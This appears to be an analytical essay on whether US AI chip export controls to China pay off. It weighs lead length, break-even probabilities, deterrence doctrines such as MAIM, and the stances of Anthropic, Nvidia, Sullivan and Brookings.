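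The rival can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. To make MAIM more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on what would provoke each step and to build data centres away from cities.

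Whether an attack makes sense to the rival depends roughly on this condition:

chance that the attack works × chance that waiting ends in domination × loss from domination > cost of attacking

A larger American lead can make a rival more likely to attack. Suppose the rival rates domination as a loss of 100 and the war that might follow an attack as a loss of 20, and thinks an attack has a 50% chance of working. If it sees a 20% chance that waiting ends in domination, attacking reduces its expected loss from domination by 10, which is less than the loss of 20 from war, so it waits. If a larger lead raises that chance to 60%, the reduction is 30, so it attacks.

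In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the main dangers of a race. They think it is most likely when the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Such a promise would lower the second term in the formula without shortening the lead, but a rival would need some way to check it.

Sabotage usually only delays a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. But a cyberattack that delayed the leading American developers by six months would let a follower six months behind catch up.

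In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that MAIM would work the way nuclear deterrence does. A missile launch is obvious, but a government may not know how close a rival's AI is to a dangerous level. It might attack too early because of a false alarm, or too late to matter. A developer could also spread its work over many sites, which would make an attack less likely to succeed.

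### Would a clear lead deter China?

Supporters of denial argue that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, because each country has reason to fear losing everything through a small mistake or a week's delay. Aschenbrenner thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win, because China would then gain more from sharing the benefits than from continuing to race. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei similarly suggested that a coalition of democracies first secure its lead and then offer other countries access to AI if they stop competing.

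The formula supports this argument too. A leader with time to spare can protect its data centres and prepare to retaliate. In the second example, if better protection cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 30%, attacking would be worth 18. That is less than its cost of 20, so the rival would wait.

During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union did not attack the United States, but it also refused to give in and hurried to build its own bomb. China may respond the same way to an AI lead it expects to close. The most dangerous time is probably when the lead is growing fast enough to frighten China but the United States has not yet secured its data centres. Denial could bring that time closer, especially if controls tightened just as AI research was speeding up.

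### Talks during denial

Chip controls have annoyed Beijing without ending its talks with Washington on AI. In November 2024, two years after the first broad controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. In September 2026 the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

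The remote-access rule was a harder test, because the Commerce Department issued it only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group calls it the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders. The meeting still went ahead, and Trump spoke afterward of "joint guardrails".

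That shows only that the two governments can talk about AI while one denies the other chips, not that they can agree to anything that requires either to make a sacrifice. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. An agreement to slow AI development would need inspections of data centres, which China may be less willing to accept from a country that uses information about China's chips to tighten export controls.

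The United States could also bargain with the controls. Winter-Levy describes a "strategy of leverage", in which it uses access to its AI technology to obtain concessions, including on safety standards. Both sides suspended measures in October 2025, which showed that such exchanges are possible. Congress has since left the president less room to offer such a deal. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that any door through which advanced chips reach China "must be slammed shut", and its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also attacked the sales (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

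## How large must the lead be for denial to pay?

Extra months of lead are worth paying for only if they let the United States finish something that it could not otherwise have finished before China caught up. Call the time this takes the time needed. It runs from the day an American developer has a capable model to the day the country has a lasting result from it. Denial changes the outcome when

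lead without denial < time needed ≤ lead with denial

It can do so only while the controls still hold China back.

### Which months make a difference

Suppose denial and tighter secrecy together lengthen China's lag from 8.5 months to 17. By the earlier lag formula, this would happen if the compute gap went from sixfold to twelvefold and the idea delay went from nothing to a year. The effect on three tasks would be:

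| Task | Time needed | 8.5-month lead | 17-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the flaws in one widely used program | 3 months | In time | In time |
| A year of extra safety work before using a dangerous model | 12 months | Too late | In time |
| Fielding a new aircraft designed around AI | 5 years | Too late | Too late |

The policy makes a difference only to the safety work. The United States would have patched the program anyway, and China would catch up long before the aircraft flew.

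Most of the gain in this example comes from secrecy. Doubling the compute gap alone would lengthen the lag to 11.8 months, slightly too short for a year of safety work. The longer idea delay from secrecy adds the other 5.2 months. If the starting lead is instead the measured one of about six months, doubling the compute gap would help only with tasks that need between six and nine months.

The task also has to begin before China closes the compute gap. Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories are unlikely to close it before 2030, so controls could help with a task that begins in 2028 but might do nothing for one that begins in 2035. The controls also have to work in the meantime, and smuggling has already weakened them.

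How long a lead must last depends on what it is for, which supporters of denial often leave vague. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other. He would ask whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the rival has countermeasures, whether the leader can deploy it at scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release. A lead in hacking might pass all four tests within weeks, but a lead in drone design can't pass them until factories build the drones.

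### The break-even chance

Nobody knows the time needed in advance, so a government has to decide on the basis of probabilities. If denial has no other effects, it pays when

chance that the time needed falls in the window × value of the prize > cost of denial

The window is the range between the two leads, 8.5 to 17 months in the example. If the prize is worth 20 times the cost of denial, denial pays only if its chance of winning the prize exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A $50 billion cost would correspond to a $1 trillion prize, about 3% of annual output in a $30 trillion economy. If the United States would waste half of its opportunities, the prize is worth only 10 times the cost, and the break-even chance is 10%.

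Denial may also change the risk of war. Suppose a war would mean a loss of 100. If denial raises that risk by one percentage point, it adds 1 to the expected loss, and the break-even chance doubles to 10%.

Faster Chinese self-reliance weakens the case for denial in a different way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the United States will need the lead only after the controls have stopped working. The extra months would then help only half the time, which also raises the break-even chance to 10%. If a stronger Chinese chip industry had a 5% chance of making the United States lose the prize in that later period, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 5% × 20 = 0.5, and the break-even chance would rise to 15%.

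| Side effects of denial | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| War 1 point more likely | 10% |
| War 5 points more likely | 30% |
| War 1 point less likely | 0% |
| 50% chance that the lead is needed too late | 10% |
| The same, with a stronger Chinese chip industry | 15% |
| The same, with war 1 point more likely | 25% |

The fourth row is there because supporters of denial think a clear lead deters China. If a lead lowers the risk of war by even one percentage point, denial pays for itself even if the extra months are useless. Nobody can forecast a change nearly that small, yet in this example it matters as much as all the economic costs.

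Suppose the time needed could be anything from one month to ten years, with each doubling equally likely, so that one to two months is as likely as five to ten years. That range contains almost seven doublings. If the lead doubles from 8.5 to 17 months, the window covers one of them, so the time needed has about a 14% chance of falling within it.

More realistic policies would justify less cost and risk. Doubling the compute gap would extend today's measured lead from six months to 9.3, which has a 9% chance of turning a lead too short to use into one that is long enough. Moving from Rhodium Group's loose policy to its strict one would extend the lead in 2027 from 9.2 months to 11.8, which has a 5% chance of doing so. With a prize of 20, doubling the gap would be worth its cost but would not justify a one-point rise in the risk of war, and the strict policy would only break even. Someone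 who thought most uses of a lead took six months to a year would estimate much higher chances.

A much larger prize strengthens the case for denial, but it also gives China more reason to fight. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, which it finds common among American policymakers, that whoever reaches something like AGI wins. If winning is worth 1,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%, and almost any extra month of lead seems worth the economic cost. But China would see an American prize that large as a disaster. If war would also be a loss of 1,000, and denial made it five percentage points more likely, the break-even chance would return to 5.1%. The economic cost hardly matters at such stakes, so denial is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than it raises the chance of war.

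Some benefits grow with each extra month, whether or not a deadline is met. For example, defenders can fix more software. In the earlier illustration, a six-month head start in spreading AI through the economy was worth $225 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, 3.3 more months would be worth about $124 billion a year, but only if having better models made companies adopt AI sooner.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

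Jake Sullivan, who set the "as large of a lead as possible" standard in 2022, has since offered a way to decide when such a lead is worth having. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, described it in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a repost of their article. They ask three questions:

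- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, which far outpaces people and improves itself, or will it be "bounded and jagged", reaching limits for a time and staying uneven across skills?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it saving its resources to imitate and spread what others invent?

The answers combine into eight possible worlds. Export controls matter most in the four where China is racing. The last column below applies the break-even rule with invented numbers. The prize is worth 100 with superintelligence and 10 without it, and the extra months have a 15% chance of determining who wins it if copying is hard and 5% if copying is easy.

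| World | AI progress | Copying | Advice on export controls | Expected benefit, for a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce | 15 |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Depends on why copying is easy | 5 |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Keep them, without hindering the spread of American AI abroad | 1.5 |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Less useful, and harmful in extreme cases | 0.5 |

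In World One, the United States might also need a new Manhattan Project and would have to protect model weights and data centres from theft and sabotage. World Three is the most complicated case. If copying is easy because China has built its own good chips and software, Sullivan and Feldman consider chip controls "essentially useless". If copying is easy because of distillation, theft or ideas that spread quickly, the controls can still delay China. The evidence on Huawei's output and on distillation better fits the second explanation.

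When China isn't racing, the United States has a more comfortable lead and has room to slow down for safety. But Sullivan and Feldman warn that China would probably start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so the US government could not count on China staying out of the race.

Their three questions correspond to parts of the break-even rule. Superintelligence raises the value of the prize, the difficulty of copying determines how many months denial adds, and China's strategy determines how far behind it starts. However, the grid doesn't measure the lead in months. The closest the article comes is a remark that, if progress leads to superintelligence, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". If that is true of the lead the United States already has, it supports protecting that lead, but not necessarily giving anything up to lengthen it.

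China is probably somewhere between racing and not racing. Its developers compete hard for the frontier but with much less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft made about $80 billion in AI capital investments in 2025. Alibaba's planned yearly average is less than a quarter of Microsoft's 2025 figure. Sullivan and Feldman expect such partial investment to make China more likely to follow closely or even catch up unexpectedly.

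They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst worlds, preferring policies they can reverse. This somewhat favours denial, because a government that refuses a licence this year can grant it next year, but cannot recall chips that have already reached Shenzhen. But the factories China builds in response are just as permanent. Better enforcement is easier to defend in every case, since Rhodium Group considers closing the smuggling and remote-access loopholes a prerequisite for either a strict policy or a transactional one.

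### Does denial need superintelligence?

Sullivan called the Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales "nuts". Brookings' commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (26 February 2026) uses the grid to defend the decision.

The commentary traces the 2022 controls to a belief in scaling laws, under which AI improves predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. If superintelligence was close and only America had the chips for it, delaying China by a few years could have given the United States a permanent advantage. It argues that by early 2026 scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". Benchmark gains were modest, and the leading models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and ease of use. Chinese companies were making popular models despite the controls, and Zhipu (now Z.AI) had relied entirely on Chinese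 chips for GLM-5. On this view, denial gave up the high end of the world's largest chip market for very little benefit.

The claim of a plateau has not held up. Less than six weeks after the commentary came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR later found that the company's models were improving faster than before. The leading models are not interchangeable either, since CAISI's unseen programming tasks showed a clear gap between the best American and Chinese models.

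A narrower version of the premise is still plausible, because faster progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if scaling laws continue to hold, but that it "is not a given". In Epoch AI's October test, AI still struggled to invent training methods.

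A real plateau in AI progress would not by itself justify loosening export controls. The commentary assumes that superintelligence would be hard to copy, but Sullivan and Feldman treat the difficulty of copying as a separate question from whether AI reaches superintelligence. In their World Five, there is no superintelligence, but export controls are still valuable because copying is hard. The case for selling H200s depends on World Seven, where AI is both bounded and easy to copy.

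The evidence on copying is mixed. GLM-5 supports Brookings's argument, but other Chinese successes depended on American hardware. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. These reports suggest that the controls had gaps, and are poor evidence that Chinese chips would have been good enough. The November rule now covers some of those gaps.

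The grid uses invented numbers to show how confident someone would have to be to reject denial. If copying is easy, denial is still worthwhile when the chance of superintelligence arriving while the controls work is above 11%. If denial also makes war one percentage point more likely, that threshold rises to 33%. The commentary says "not imminent" without giving a probability. The phrase could mean 5% or 30%, and the two call for different policies.

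### What each side is asking for

The two sides of the American debate disagree about how much recursive self-improvement will matter and, usually without saying so, about how much time a lead must provide.

| Position | Lead it implies | Has it named a number? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One to two years, kept through the late 2020s | Yes, 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Denial weakens its Chinese competitors |
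| Huang | Any lead at all | No | Nvidia sells the chips |
| Sullivan | As long as possible | Only for chips, under the older policy he rejected | None apparent |
| Brookings | Long enough to reach superintelligence first, otherwise little | Only a delay of "a few years" | None apparent |
| Parrack | A short one, if the compute gap lasts | A 9-to-1 compute gap, not a target in months | None apparent |

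Anthropic is the most specific, giving both the figure of 12 to 24 months and the period when the lead would matter. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting that his measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he considers the most important period. That period would end between 2029 and 2031, so the controls might still be working for most of it.

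Only some of the company's reasons support a lead of 12 to 24 months. If a government can field new AI abilities within weeks, as the company claims, today's lead is already long enough for military use, and another year would add little. The extra time has to be for slower work, such as negotiating international rules for AI or doing the additional year or two of safety research that Amodei wants. But the earlier arithmetic supported only the lower end of the 12-to-24-month range.

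Anthropic also expects a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish line. In that case, whether denial is worthwhile would not depend on any single task. The United States would have to renew and pay for its lead with each new generation of models.

Anthropic would gain commercially from denial. Chinese developers sell cheaper rivals to its models, and because AI chips are scarce, American developers can buy those that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba. Sullivan and Feldman, who support export controls in several of the worlds they consider, describe the controls as part of an "implicit subsidy" for the American AI industry, because they hold back its strongest competitors and steer private capital towards it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude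 in China, and it supports speed limits that would restrict its own research. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Huang's standard, that America should be first in line for the best chips, makes sense if the lead the United States needs is either very short or very long. If a few weeks are enough, the United States already has them. If AI takes decades to spread, a few more months of lead hardly matter compared with how many countries build on American technology. His position is weakest if the United States needs a lead of about a year, because selling China more chips could then keep it from finishing what it needs the lead for.

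Huang's interest is as obvious as Anthropic's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the market's importance to him with that of the One Ring in Tolkien's novels. While supply is short, Nvidia can sell most of its chips elsewhere. It therefore has more to lose in later years, when supply catches up with demand and Huawei may also be exporting.

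Unlike Sullivan's 2022 standard, the break-even rule gives officials a reason to stop. Suppose the lead starts at six months, each doubling of the compute gap adds 3.3 months and costs 1 unit, and the prize is worth 20 units. If the time needed is spread evenly over doublings of time, as before, the chance that the extra months make the lead long enough is 9% for the first doubling of the gap, 6% for the second and just under 5% for the third. Breaking even requires 5%, so denial should stop after the second doubling, with a lead of about 12.6 months. If the prize were worth 100 units, denial should continue far beyond that. Seeking the largest possible lead is right only for someone who thinks the prize is enormous and that extra pressure on China won't start a war.

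Parrack thinks the compute gap matters more than the lead in months, which he calls "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy American models overnight. He argues that the United States has enough computing power to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker, even if China's models are equally good. On this view, compute denial can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lengthen the lead.
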